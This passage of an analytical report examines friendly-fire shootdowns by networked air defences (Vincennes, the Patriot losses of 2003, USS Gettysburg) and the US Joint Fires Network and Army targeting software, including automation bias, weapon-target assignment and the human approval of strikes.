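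Fogarty gave the matter no weight. In his opinion no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, and "a LINK-11 track crossover problem did not occur". He was right about 4131, but the number that two aircraft carried in turn was 4474. His own timeline gives the historians some support. At 06:52 one operator called up track 4474 for five seconds and would have seen an aircraft 204 km away, flying at 448 knots. Two of the crew later remembered the airliner flying at 445 or 450 knots, though it never exceeded about 385.

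The link certainly reused the number, but whether the mix-up reached the captain remains unproven. It would explain the remembered speed better than the repeated reports of a descent. The ship's computer had carried the airliner as 4131 since 06:48, and Fogarty estimated that the captain began to hear it was descending about five minutes later. The coordinator who reported the descent was following the airliner on his own console. Several people remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, and Fogarty attributed one of these memories to the wreck, which fell past that height 33 seconds after the hit. The recordings did not cover the captain's console, so what he called up on it is unknown.

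### The Tornado and the Hornet

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft within two weeks. Patriot is a truck-mounted system that can fire at aircraft and missiles. The two losses happened in different ways.

On 22 March a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait at about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it, killing the pilot and navigator. The battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. On the battery crew's display, its symbol seemed to be coming straight at them, and they had about one minute to decide. They sent an identification challenge, received no answer and fired in self-defence.

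The British board of inquiry found several causes for the shootdown. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Army had programmed the computer to recognise every type of anti-radiation missile in the world. The criteria were so broad that a Tornado descending to land met them. The board thought the Army should have limited them to the weapons Iraq was known to have.

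Two kinds of identification failed. The battery could send encrypted Mode 4 challenges, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply. The transponder had worked in a ground check before engine start, and the cockpit instruments may not have shown the fault. All coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, which is unencrypted, but the battery had not loaded the codes needed to recognise it.

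The battery also had no data link, because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it reached its battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew identify the Tornado as friendly, even without a working transponder. The missing equipment may also have made it harder to obtain the Mode 1 codes. The crew had learned in training to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but had little practice at spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado because its flight path was changing.

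On 2 April a Patriot killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot who was flying an F/A-18 Hornet back to the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk*, as The Register (2004) reported. Later accounts, based on the Army's review of its Patriot crews, trace his death to a false track of a ballistic missile heading for the batteries. Interference between several Patriot radars working close together probably produced the track. Patriot, like Aegis, has an automatic mode, which it uses against ballistic missiles. According to these accounts, the order was only to ready the launchers, but because the system was in automatic mode, a ready launcher fired, and the interceptors' seekers then found the Hornet. There is less public evidence for this sequence than for the British findings, and the interference in particular is inferred.

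If the accounts are right, better identification of aircraft would have helped the Tornado's crew more than White, because the Army's computer mislabelled the Tornado, while the track that led to White's death did not come from his aircraft.

### USS *Gettysburg*

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two US Navy F/A-18F Super Hornets over the Red Sea. One missile hit the first jet, whose crew survived, and the other jet narrowly escaped. The *Gettysburg* was escorting the carrier *Harry S. Truman*, which had just launched its first strike on the Houthis, the Yemeni movement then firing drones and missiles at ships. The Navy released its investigation on 4 December 2025, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

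Both systems that should have marked the jets as friendly had been unreliable for weeks. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that Link 16 had "noticeably degraded", with regular outages, and that the cruiser's identification equipment had failed several times. The strike aircraft took off at around 5 p.m., and Link 16 was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m.

The Houthis responded sooner than the Navy had expected. Commanders sent some of the strike aircraft to intercept drones and missiles instead of bringing them back. This surprised the cruiser's captain so much that he called his superiors to object. Observers on the *Gettysburg* later believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets still in the air appeared on the cruiser's displays as "unknown". Investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that the data link and the identification equipment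 were working.

A change of shift made this worse, because the new operators did not know about the fault in the identification equipment, The Washington Times (2025) reports. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that fault reports were not reaching the people who needed them, and that the ship had recently reduced its main radar's coverage while a helicopter landed.

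The crew mistook the first jet, which was carrying fuel for other aircraft, for a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. Its pilot at first thought the cruiser's missile was aimed at a drone or a cruise missile. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* recounts that the cruiser's missile then turned towards him.

Navy investigators were much harder on this captain than Fogarty had been on his. They called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose, and said that action at several levels could have prevented it. In a statement carried by Janes, the Navy also blamed too little joint training between the cruiser and the carrier group, poor cohesion across the group and a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that nobody challenged the decision firmly enough. The equipment faults explain why the jets had no friendly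 label, but not why the crew went from "unknown" to "cruise missile" and fired, for which investigators held the captain partly responsible.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Three US F-15Es crashed in Kuwait at the start of March 2026, early in the air campaign against Iran, and all six crew members survived. US Central Command confirmed that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake, according to SlashGear's *This American Fighter Jet Has Never Lost An In-Air Battle*. The Wall Street Journal's sources blamed a single Kuwaiti F/A-18, but Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ* noted that Reuters could not verify this. No official finding on why the pilot fired, or whether data sharing failed, appears to be public.

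### Created, spread or left uncorrected

Few of these errors depended on a network. The clearest one that did was the reuse of the number 4474, which required three ships on one link, though its effect is in doubt. The false ballistic missile required several radars close together, if the usual explanation is right. The Tornado's label came from one battery's computer, and the stray military code came from one operator's equipment on one ship.

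The *Gettysburg* case is less clear-cut. The Navy had made Link 16 part of how ships identified friendly forces, so when the link failed, aircraft that would otherwise have been labelled friendly became unknown. The link did not, however, identify the jets as missiles. A crew that never had such a link would presumably have used other procedures and known that a missing label was little evidence that an aircraft was hostile.

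The misidentification of Iran Air 655 as an F-14 shows how an error spreads. The supervisor's report went out over the ship's internal circuits, onto the large display and then by radio to the task force commander. He agreed that *Vincennes* could fire if its warnings failed, but he had no usable live data link and could not check the ship's report, so his approval added no new evidence. An early-warning aircraft from the carrier *Forrestal* also received the track over Link 11, but its own sensors never detected the airliner, so it could not independently confirm the track.

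The false information spread mostly by voice, while the data link carried accurate data. Seconds before firing its missiles, *Vincennes* sent the other ships an altitude of 12,500 feet over the link for an aircraft that its own crew believed was diving.

The most common failure was that correct information existed but did not reach the person deciding. On the *Sides*, one operator had read the civilian code and judged the aircraft to be a pilgrimage flight, and the ship's captain concluded that it was no threat. He did not pass on his view because, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he assumed the more advanced cruiser had a better picture. The link showed both captains the same aircraft in the same place, but not that they disagreed about what it was. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado needed its battalion's view of the airspace but lacked the equipment to receive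 it. On the *Gettysburg*, the previous shift could have warned the next one that a missing friendly label might be the ship's own fault.

In all three cases the crews also treated silence as evidence of hostility. The airliner did not answer the radio, the Tornado did not answer the battery, and the Super Hornets had no friendly label. Silence is weaker evidence when more friendly aircraft are flying. If 1,000 friendly aircraft pass a battery for every anti-radiation missile fired at it, and 1 per cent of them have a dead transponder, ten friendly aircraft and one missile will fail to answer. If two of those ten descend towards the battery as a missile would, a crew that fires at every silent, descending track will shoot down two friendly aircraft for each missile it stops. These numbers are invented, but the proportions were probably worse in 2003, when many coalition aircraft were flying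 and the Iraqi air defences fired few anti-radiation missiles, if any.

Shootdowns are a biased sample of how networked air defences perform. Investigators write reports when an air defence crew hits the wrong aircraft, but nobody keeps a comparable record of the times a friendly symbol on a display stopped a crew from firing. The cases can show how networks fail, but not whether networks cause more of these accidents than they prevent.

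### Automation bias

Psychologists divide automation bias into two kinds of error. People either follow a machine's wrong advice despite evidence against it, or miss a problem because the machine did not alert them. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some volunteers in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was usually right. Those volunteers monitored their instruments less well than volunteers without the aid. Some followed its advice even when it contradicted instruments they knew were fully reliable.

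The Tornado loss is the closest match, and the Army had partly trained the bias into its crews by teaching them to trust the system. The match is imperfect because the volunteers had good instruments to compare with the aid, while the Patriot crew had one minute, no data link and an identification check that had just failed in a way that matched the computer's classification. A more sceptical crew's only useful option would have been to wait, at some risk of being hit themselves.

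On the *Gettysburg*, the error was closer to the second kind. The operators assumed that the link and the identification equipment were working because they noticed no sign of a fault on their displays.

The *Vincennes* is close to a counterexample, because its computer had the right altitude and the right code but the crew believed one another instead. The adviser who passed on the false descent told investigators that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable, and that "data to me doesn't mean anything". Telling crews to distrust their computers might have saved the Tornado, but it would have made this accident more likely. Both crews lacked a quick way to compare the computer's label with the measurements behind it. Fogarty recommended that Aegis be able to show altitude on the large display, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs wanted it to indicate whether an aircraft was ascending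 or descending.

### Accidents in tightly coupled systems

Charles Perrow's 2003 objection to network-centric warfare drew on a theory from his book *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The book classifies systems by their complexity and how tightly they are coupled. In a complex system, small faults can combine in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot see at the time. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last, leaving little time to think. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will sooner or later have a serious accident, even if everyone behaves sensibly. He called such accidents normal because they follow from the design, however rare they are. Extra safety devices may not help, because each one adds more parts that can interact.

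Air defence has both properties. A junior defence minister, Caplin (2004), told the British Parliament that the loss of the Tornado had no single cause, and the board listed eight contributory factors. Most were harmless by themselves. Aircraft fly safely with broken transponders, and batteries can operate for days with missing codes. The factors became lethal in combination within about a minute, and neither the aircrew nor the battery knew about the other's fault.

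Safeguards can also fail together, which makes a system less safe than it would be if they failed independently. Two identification checks that each fail one time in 20 will both fail one time in 400 if the failures are unrelated, but one time in 20 if the same missing equipment causes them all. The battery's missing communications equipment left it without its view of the airspace and may also be why it had no Mode 1 codes.

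Supporters of networking can cite the same documents. The British board stated that a working Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement, and thought a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have led the battery's crew to identify the Tornado. Perrow's theory tends to treat each added connection as another way to fail, but this battery was dangerous largely because it had too few connections. The *Gettysburg*'s crew would also have been much less likely to fire if Link 16 and the identification equipment had been working properly.

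Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who studied American aircraft carriers in the 1980s, offer another reply. They found that crews ran complex, hurried flight operations with few serious accidents. They credited constant training, overlapping checks and junior sailors' freedom to stop anything unsafe. The Navy's findings on the *Gettysburg* fit this view well. A group that had trained together, with someone prepared to object loudly, might have coped with the same broken equipment.

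These replies are persuasive for the Tornado and the *Gettysburg*, where the investigators themselves identified what would have helped. They are weaker for the *Vincennes*, which had a good radar, a working link and the correct data on board. Its crew were already ignoring that data, and more information would have competed for their attention. The *Sides* could have helped, but only if its captain had radioed the better-equipped *Vincennes* to disagree.

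Perrow's theory is more useful for explaining why investigators keep finding long lists of small causes than for deciding what to fix. The most useful fixes in these cases reveal a fault before it endangers an aircraft. After the Tornado loss, the head of RAF Strike Command called for a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure, and for a controller to check each aircraft's transponder replies after take-off. The second measure would also reveal a fault that the aircraft's own warning light missed, but it would not help if a missile battery had not loaded the right codes.

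## The Joint Fires Network

US Indo-Pacific Command directs American forces across roughly half the globe. In a war there, its staff might have to choose among bombers, submarines, ships and land-based launchers thousands of kilometres apart, belonging to several services and allies. The Joint Fires Network (JFN) is meant to show all these forces the same targets and help commanders decide which should attack each one. "Fires" is the military word for attacks with missiles, bombs and shells, and the Pentagon also counts cyber attacks among JFN's options.

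JFN does a different job from the Navy's CEC, which sends radar measurements between ships quickly enough to steer an interceptor. *Defense Command and Control*, an April 2025 audit by the US Government Accountability Office, lists JFN as a "fires-informing decision network" for the higher levels of command. JFN is therefore used mainly in the target step of the kill chain, where staff choose a weapon and get approval to use it.

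### From "cage match" to program office

In Breaking Defense's *‘Who should shoot who?’*, Thomas Browning, the Pentagon research official who oversaw the prototype, traced JFN to a 2019 meeting of the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, the senior officers who decide what capabilities the services need. The council concluded that the command methods of 2019 would not be good enough for a war in 2025. Even with a perfect view of every friendly and enemy unit, someone would still have to decide which unit should fire at which target.

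Admiral John Aquilino, who led Indo-Pacific Command until 2024, turned this concern into a project by asking each service to show him its best method for long-range joint strikes. Participants nicknamed the contest the "cage match". No service won outright. According to AFCEA's *Building a Joint Fires Network*, a conference report by an association of military communications specialists, the command took a way to quickly turn intelligence into a standard format from the Navy, sensors from the Marine Corps, and the architecture, secure routing and help with a shared data store from the Air Force.

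Aquilino wanted results within months. In April 2023 he told the research team that they were making "toys" when he needed "real capability" for a war he might have to fight. Breaking Defense names China's goal of being able to conquer Taiwan by 2027 as a major reason for the hurry.

Aquilino said in The War Zone's *Blind, See, Kill* that the first experiments connected eight nodes and then 20. A node is a place where staff can use the network, such as a headquarters or a ship. The command then planned two prototypes. AFCEA's *Initial Joint Fires Network To Be Ready Next Month* reported in November 2023 that version 0.5 would be ready that December, and that version 1.0 would have six nodes in time for Valiant Shield, a large exercise in the western Pacific in June 2024. Units would keep the prototypes after trying them, and engineers would change the tools based on the units' comments. Public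 accounts do not define a node precisely, so the drop from 20 to six does not necessarily mean that the network shrank.

DefenseScoop's *Indo-Pacific Command to test prototype of Joint Fires Network this year* reports that in March 2024 the command asked Congress for $122.7 million on top of the Pentagon's budget request to speed up work on JFN. Aquilino told senators that JFN combined the best parts of the services' networking projects and of Assault Breaker II, a research programme modelled on the 1978 original.

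After Valiant Shield, Browning said his team had received confirmation that it was "on the right path". He promised a "combat-representative" version 1.0 by the end of 2024 and version 2.0 in 2025. He gave no measurements in public, such as how many targets the network handled, how long each took or how often officers rejected a suggested weapon. His remarks show that the Pentagon was satisfied enough to continue, but they are little evidence that JFN made attacks faster or more accurate.

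The Pentagon gave the project to the Air Force, whose office for command, control, communications and battle management already ran about 50 related programmes. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes the original JFN as an ambitious, under-funded experiment, one of several that regional commands had improvised for lack of a Pentagon-wide system. Miyi Chung, a technical director at the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's main networks, complained that "each theater is implementing its own flavor of CJADC2".

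On 1 October 2025 the Air Force opened an integrated program office for JFN in San Diego, with a Navy deputy and staff from other services. *C3BM takes lead on Joint Fires Network* (Blumenstein, 2026) quotes the office's leader, Colonel Alex Constantine, who described its task as wrapping "a layer" around the prototype so that the military could manage, support and expand it. Version 2.0 appears to have slipped. HigherGov's *Joint Fires Network (JFN)*, a summary of a Pentagon budget sheet, put its release in fiscal 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026.

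### A shared record of every target

Many US operations centres still depend on what GAO calls "swivel chair" analysis. An analyst turns between screens showing data from different systems and types the results into yet another system. Some of this retyping is needed because the systems use different formats, and some because the data are classified at different levels. It takes time, and the analyst may mistype a coordinate.

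JFN replaces the retyping with what Blumenstein calls an "object-based common data layer". In such a design, each target is a single digital record that holds its position, identity, sources and any orders to attack it. Every program reads and updates the same record, so if a drone sends a new position, the map, the planning tool and the list of approved strikes all change together.

A common layer also reduces the number of connections engineers have to build. GAO estimates that using all the available data in a battle would require linking hundreds of critical systems. Directly linking every pair of 200 systems would take 19,900 connections, while linking each system to a common layer would take 200. But a fault in the layer can affect every system connected to it.

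Users see the records on a common operating picture and work on them with planning tools. HigherGov's list of tools for version 2.0 includes software for planning attacks across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. It also includes "predictive" reconnaissance, which presumably suggests where to point sensors next. Aquilino wanted every node to have "the same exact targeting level quality picture", so that any unit could keep fighting if an enemy destroyed a headquarters.

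That is a more ambitious goal than GAO's definition suggests, because a shared display is often too out of date to aim a missile. According to budget documents quoted by DefenseScoop, sensors feeding JFN "can provide targeting guidance to key weapons systems". The documents do not give an update rate or a position error, the two figures that would show whether JFN's tracks are of fire-control quality.

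### Getting the data through

A network that depended on satellites alone would be easy to disrupt. At the 2023 conference Commodore Matthew Bowen, a Canadian officer serving at the command, called for landlines, fibre-optic cable and 5G as well, so that data could reach scattered units by several routes. A colleague suggested adding ground stations next to intelligence centres, so that large files would not have to pass through a low-bandwidth satellite uplink. The command's communications director was less concerned and expected growing commercial satellite capacity to meet the need.

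DISA is responsible for moving the data. HigherGov's summary of the agency's budget sheet describes software that reroutes traffic automatically when conditions change, and nodes at the front that keep working when an enemy cuts or jams their link to the centre. A node that has lost its link can still show the last positions it received, but they soon go out of date.

HigherGov reports that JFN operates as a Special Access Program, a category for information so sensitive that a top-secret clearance alone is not enough to see it. This secrecy protects the sensors that supplied the data, but a launcher crew may lack permission to see the record of the target it has to attack. Version 2.0 changes the "multi-level security" design, which lets people with different clearances use one system and see only what each is allowed to see.

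Allies are even harder to include. Aquilino said he had 16 separate networks for working with partners and could not get two of them "on the same piece of glass". He thought the agreements would take longer than the technology, because they were all bilateral. In GAO's example, the United States might have data-sharing agreements with both Australia and Japan, but those two could not join the same data-sharing network unless they also had an agreement with each other.

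In 2026, allies shared one operating picture and planning tools with American forces for the first time, according to a US general quoted in UA.News' *US Command Says It Has a Common Operational Picture with Partners*, which summarises an October 2026 article in Breaking Defense. They used the PACOM Mission Network, which seems to be separate from JFN. Aquilino had also described the partner network and the fires network as two projects, so allies may be able to see a shared map without seeing JFN's targets.

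JFN is also supposed to spread beyond the Pacific. HigherGov lists a first operations centre at Indo-Pacific Command and further nodes at the US commands for cyberspace, space and Europe, and at Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces.

### One target, from satellite to launcher

Public documents describe the parts of JFN but not a complete engagement, so this sequence is a reconstruction. Suppose a satellite photographs a hostile warship in the Philippine Sea. Twenty minutes later, a patrol aircraft detects a naval radar about 15 km from where the ship was photographed. Software converts both reports to the standard format, calculates that one ship could have covered the distance, and creates a single record with the ship's type from the photograph and the newer position from the aircraft.

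The warship now appears at every node, from Hawaii to a command post on a Pacific island. It matches a priority the commander has set, so the planning tool looks for weapons that could reach it. The tool finds a Marine launcher 180 km away, a bomber two hours away and a submarine that can receive orders only near the surface. It ranks the launcher first because the launcher can fire soonest.

Staff check the rules of engagement, nearby merchant ships and the flight paths of friendly aircraft. A commander approves the attack, and the order goes to the Marines. Constantine says that JFN "touches multiple parts" of planning, fire control and execution, but is mainly for planners at the combatant command and the levels below. So the Marines' own equipment probably still aims and launches the missile.

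At 900 km/h the missile takes 12 minutes to arrive, so either someone has to keep tracking the warship or the missile's own seeker has to find it. Staff have to update the record after a hit, because otherwise the planning tool may assign a second weapon to a sinking ship.

The most likely serious error is a false match between the two original reports, which would show every node the warship's identity at another vessel's position. Officers in Hawaii and on the island would agree about the target, but their agreement would add no more evidence than the task force commander's approval did for Iran Air 655. An officer could discover the mistake only by opening both reports, which would require time and clearance.

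### Whether the network can fire by itself

AFCEA reported in 2023 that JFN would ultimately include "automation of fire control functions", which could mean anything from calculating an aiming point to launching a missile. The later budget summaries describe a system that helps senior decision-makers allocate weapons, which implies that a person still decides. No public source shows JFN firing a weapon without human approval, and nothing in the published plans requires automatic firing. However, because so much of JFN is secret, the lack of public evidence is less conclusive than it would be for an ordinary programme.

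Approval may still become a formality if there are enough targets. Aquilino's measure of success was 1,000 targets in 24 hours, with data good enough to attack them. One officer working all 24 hours would have 86 seconds to approve each strike. GAO reports that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps processed 55 targets a day in one operation, or one every 26 minutes. According to GAO, corps officials think advanced AI could raise this to 5,000 a day, or one every 17 seconds.

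A commander could divide the work among 50 approving officers on duty around the clock, which would leave each officer more than 14 minutes per target at 5,000 targets a day. But it would be hard to staff every hour of the day with 50 people who have the training, clearance and authority to approve a strike. If the Pentagon buys software that finds a hundred times as many targets without adding people to check them, each check will have to be much shorter, whatever the policy on human judgment requires.

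### Which weapon for which target

Browning described two ways to get the allocation wrong. Headquarters could try to order every shot itself, or the units could all fire at the most obvious target, as in "kids' soccer, where everyone just chases the ball." Operations researchers have studied how to assign weapons to targets since the 1950s and call it the weapon-target assignment problem. Public sources do not reveal which method JFN's tools use, but the standard formula shows the information any such tool needs.

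Let V_j be the value of destroying target j, and p_ij the probability that one weapon of type i destroys it. The unknown is x_ij, the number of weapons of type i to send at target j. The planner looks for the whole numbers x_ij that minimise

Σ_j V_j Π_i (1 − p_ij)^(x_ij)

while using no more of each weapon than is in stock, so that Σ_j x_ij ≤ s_i, where s_i is the stock of type i. The term 1 − p_ij is the chance that the target survives one shot. Multiplying these chances gives the probability that it survives everything sent at it, and multiplying again by V_j gives the value the planner should expect to leave standing. The sum covers all the targets.

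Suppose there are two weapons and two targets, A worth 10 and B worth 6. Weapon 1 destroys A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.7. Weapon 2 destroys A with probability 0.7 but B with probability only 0.1, perhaps because it cannot penetrate B's armour.

The better weapon, weapon 1, should go to the less valuable target, B, because weapon 2 is almost as good against A but nearly useless against B. The expected value destroyed is then 10 × 0.7 + 6 × 0.7 = 11.2. An officer in a hurry might instead send weapon 1 at A, the most valuable target, and weapon 2 at B, which lowers the expected value to 10 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.1 = 8.6.

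| Plan | Expected value destroyed | Expected value left | Value destroyed if B is a decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon 1 at A, weapon 2 at B | 8.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Weapon 2 at A, weapon 1 at B | 11.2 | 4.8 | 7.0 |
| Both at A | 9.4 | 6.6 | 9.4 |
| Both at B | 4.4 | 11.6 | 0 |

An officer can match two weapons to targets on paper. But if each of 20 different weapons can go to any of ten targets, there are 10²⁰ possible plans, too many for a computer to check one by one. No known method always finds the best plan quickly for large numbers of weapons and targets, so practical software often produces a good plan that may not be the best. Such a plan can still be much better than one made by a hurried officer, which is the main argument for automating this step.

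### When the inputs are wrong

The best plan in the example can stay the same despite quite large errors in the estimated values. If A is worth 10, swapping the weapons is best as long as B is worth more than about 3.4. Below that, both weapons should go to A. A commander who rates B at 6 when its true value is 4 or 9 therefore still chooses the best plan.

Errors in identity do more harm. If B is an inflatable decoy, its true value is zero, and the plan with a predicted value of 11.2 achieves 7.0, the worst result of the three plans that fire at A. If the fusion software has swapped the labels of the two targets, the recommended plan sends weapon 1 at the real A and weapon 2 at the real B, and achieves 8.6. If B is a ferry full of passengers, the recommended plan has a 70 per cent chance of sinking it. In all three cases the screen shows 11.2, because the calculation cannot test the labels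 it receives.

The formula also assumes that each weapon hits or misses independently. A network makes independence less likely, because several missiles may rely on the same track. If they were independent, three missiles with a 0.7 chance each of hitting would leave the target a 2.7 per cent chance of survival. But if there is a 20 per cent chance that the shared track is wrong, and every missile misses when it is, the target survives at least 20 per cent of the time, however many missiles the commander sends.

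Someone also has to choose the target values, which no sensor can measure. Whether an enemy radar is worth twice as much as a fuel depot depends on what the commander intends to do next week. In a large campaign, staff would probably set values for whole classes of target, which makes this one of the most important human decisions in the chain. The officer who approves a strike sees only one recommended pairing and may not know which values produced it.

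### The Air Force tests people against software

The US Air Force has tested this kind of software in a series of experiments in Las Vegas called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In each, developers spend a short period writing software for a single decision, and battle managers then work through simulated problems with and without it.

The second experiment, in 2025, tested software for matching weapons to targets, written by six company teams and one Air Force team. The Air Force reported that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working alone, with about the same error rate.

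American, British and Canadian personnel took part in the third, later that year. According to the Air Force, software produced plans up to 90 per cent faster than people, who took about 19 minutes, and 97 per cent of the best program's plans were workable and tactically sound, compared with 48 per cent of those made by people.

The speed advantage is large enough to be believable, since comparing ranges, fuel and munitions suits a computer. The comparison of quality is less reliable. The Air Force compared the best program with people in general, which favours the software, and its summary does not give the number of plans or explain how the judges scored them. The trained battle managers' result of 48 per cent also suggests that the task was unusually hard or the conditions unfamiliar.

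Results have also varied. In September 2025 Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force described an experiment in which software wrote ten plans in about eight seconds while people wrote three in 16 minutes, but he said that not all of the software's plans were workable. The comparison should therefore include the time an officer needs to find the bad ones. Even if 97 per cent of plans were workable, a headquarters that attacked 1,000 targets a day would have to catch about 30 faulty plans daily.

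These were simulations using data the organisers supplied. They tested how well software chooses once it knows the targets, so they provide little evidence about the effects of wrong labels or late positions.

### Why the Pentagon dropped "every sensor to every shooter"

JFN is one part of CJADC2, the Pentagon's wider concept for sharing data among the services and allies. The original goal, expressed as a slogan, was to connect "every sensor-to-every shooter". A senior Air Force official told GAO that the Pentagon now largely regards that goal as "unrealistic and unhelpful". Briefing documents from 2020 to 2024 state that CJADC2 is not "primarily sensor-to-shooter".

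GAO does not give the official's reasons, but the obstacles it lists suggest several. The services bought weapons to perform well individually, often with proprietary designs and interfaces that other companies cannot freely use. Intelligence agencies follow different data standards and have their own rules on who may see what. Most of the connections would be useless anyway. A torpedo gains nothing from a radar in Alaska, and a commander who received every sensor's data would have to discard nearly all of it.

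In October 2024 the Pentagon adopted a more modest list of 12 functions under four headings: knowing the situation, planning, directing forces and working with allies. The functions include tracking targets continuously, generating possible plans and selecting the best, and managing who has authority to do what. JFN fits this list better than it fits the old slogan because it concentrates on planning and allocation.

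GAO's main criticism was that the Pentagon could not tell whether it was getting closer to these goals. The Pentagon had written seven sets of strategies, plans and designs, but none guided spending or measured progress. Officials at several regional and specialised commands could not explain how their projects contributed to CJADC2. Officials at Indo-Pacific Command, the home of JFN, were among those who asked for guidance on what to prioritise.

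The auditors also found that experimenters did not share their lessons widely. Central Command, which covers the Middle East, said that tools from one series of experiments let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours. The command's own figure does not show how many of those targets were correctly identified.

Excessive secrecy was another obstacle, and GAO found that nobody was in charge of removing it. The team coordinating CJADC2 said such problems were outside its authority. Some officials also worried that the Pentagon was becoming dependent on one company's AI software, which would make switching later expensive.

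GAO made three recommendations: create a framework to guide investment and track progress, share the lessons of experiments, and identify and address the main obstacles. The Pentagon accepted the second and third. It partly agreed with the first, saying its existing process for managing groups of related programmes would give the defence secretary the necessary information. GAO replied that this process could largely meet its concern once it matured, but the Pentagon had not fully applied it to CJADC2 at the time of the audit.

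In July 2025 the DoD Inspector General published a narrower review, *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD’s Implementation* (2025), of whether the department had effectively modernised data sharing with allies. *At last, Army seeing progress in Pacific network* (Williams, 2026) reports better news from exercises in 2026, which suggested that the Army and its foreign partners were moving closer to working from a single screen.

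### Money and status in late 2026

The budget documents of April 2026 confirm that JFN has become a regular programme. *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the research budget of the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name), lists JFN in three places.

| Who holds the money | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 request |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force | $311.4 million | $314.0 million |
| Defense Information Systems Agency | $10.0 million | $35.0 million |
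| Office of the Secretary | $10.1 million | none |
| Total | $331.5 million | $349.0 million |

The total rises by only 5 per cent, but the source of the money changes. According to the budget's column totals, the 2026 money for the Air Force and the Office of the Secretary, 97 per cent of that year's total, came from the large tax and spending law of July 2025 rather than the annual defence budget. For 2027 the Pentagon requested the whole sum through the annual budget. The change in source is a better sign of commitment than the small increase, because a programme cannot rely on one-off laws for years of maintenance and upgrades. The figures cover only unclassified research spending, so a programme as secret as JFN may have other funds.

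The cost of CJADC2 as a whole is harder to establish, because it is a concept and has no budget of its own. GAO put the Pentagon's request for CJADC2 activities at more than $1.4 billion for fiscal 2025. The 2027 request includes $1.04 billion for the Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System, a related networking programme. It also includes $2.11 billion for a line called JADC2 development and experimentation, nearly four times the 2026 figure of $569 million. These lines may not match the activities GAO counted, so the totals are not directly comparable.

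The Joint Staff, which supports the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, may provide independent evidence of how well JFN works. The Department of War's *Defense-Wide Justification Book Volume 5 of 5* (2026) lists a "Joint Fires Network Minimum User Assessment" among its projects for both 2026 and 2027. No results appear to be public. There also appears to be no public confirmation that the first operations centre has opened or that version 2.0 is in use.

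Some of the features that would matter most in a war are years away. According to HigherGov's summary of DISA's plans, work on keeping front-line nodes running without a reliable link starts between January and March 2027, and work on secure sharing with coalition partners starts between July and September 2027. Both are due to continue until the second quarter of 2028, while China aims to be able to conquer Taiwan by 2027.

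## The US Army's fire network, from Project Convergence to Next Generation Command and Control

The Joint Fires Network mainly serves planners at high headquarters. The US Army has been developing a separate network for its own formations, from a corps of tens of thousands of soldiers down to a single gun crew. The Army claimed that its first large trial, Project Convergence 2020, cut the sensor-to-shooter time from 20 minutes to 20 seconds.

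### The 20-second claim

The trial took about six weeks at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona and ended with demonstrations for generals and reporters on 21 and 23 September. Soldiers and engineers acted out a land invasion set in 2035. C4ISRNET's *The Army just conducted a massive test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020) describes how one shot came about:

1. Satellites in low orbit photographed the range and sent the images to a ground station in Washington state, about 1,700 km from Yuma.
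2. A program called Prometheus combined the sensor data and picked out likely targets.
3. The targets appeared on a digital map that soldiers at Yuma were using.
4. A second program, FIRESTORM, compared the terrain, the threats and the available weapons, and recommended a prototype long-range cannon.
5. Operators accepted the recommendation, and the cannon fired at a target 40 km away.

FIRESTORM paired weapons with targets and kept two weapons from firing at the same target. Without it, operators would have had to prevent such overlaps by telephone.

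A person approved each strike, but software had identified the target, ranked it and chosen the cannon before a commander became involved, according to Stars and Stripes' *In Arizona desert, the Army prepares to fight much faster*. In some engagements operators first sent a drone to confirm what Prometheus had found. This was sensible, since an Army official admitted that the program's accuracy was still improving. But unless the drone is already overhead, the check takes minutes, which is too long for a 20-second kill chain.

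Officials defined the 20-second goal differently. General John Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, set it before the demonstrations. *Project Convergence aims to accelerate change in modernization efforts* (Lacdan, 2020) reported it as the time to see and hit a target. To cover 40 km in that time, a shell would have to average 2,000 metres per second, roughly twice the speed at which it leaves a long-range howitzer. In Breaking Defense's *Target Gone In 20 Seconds*, Murray counted only the time until the gun fired. Officials gave C4ISRNET a version that ended earlier still, with the order to engage.

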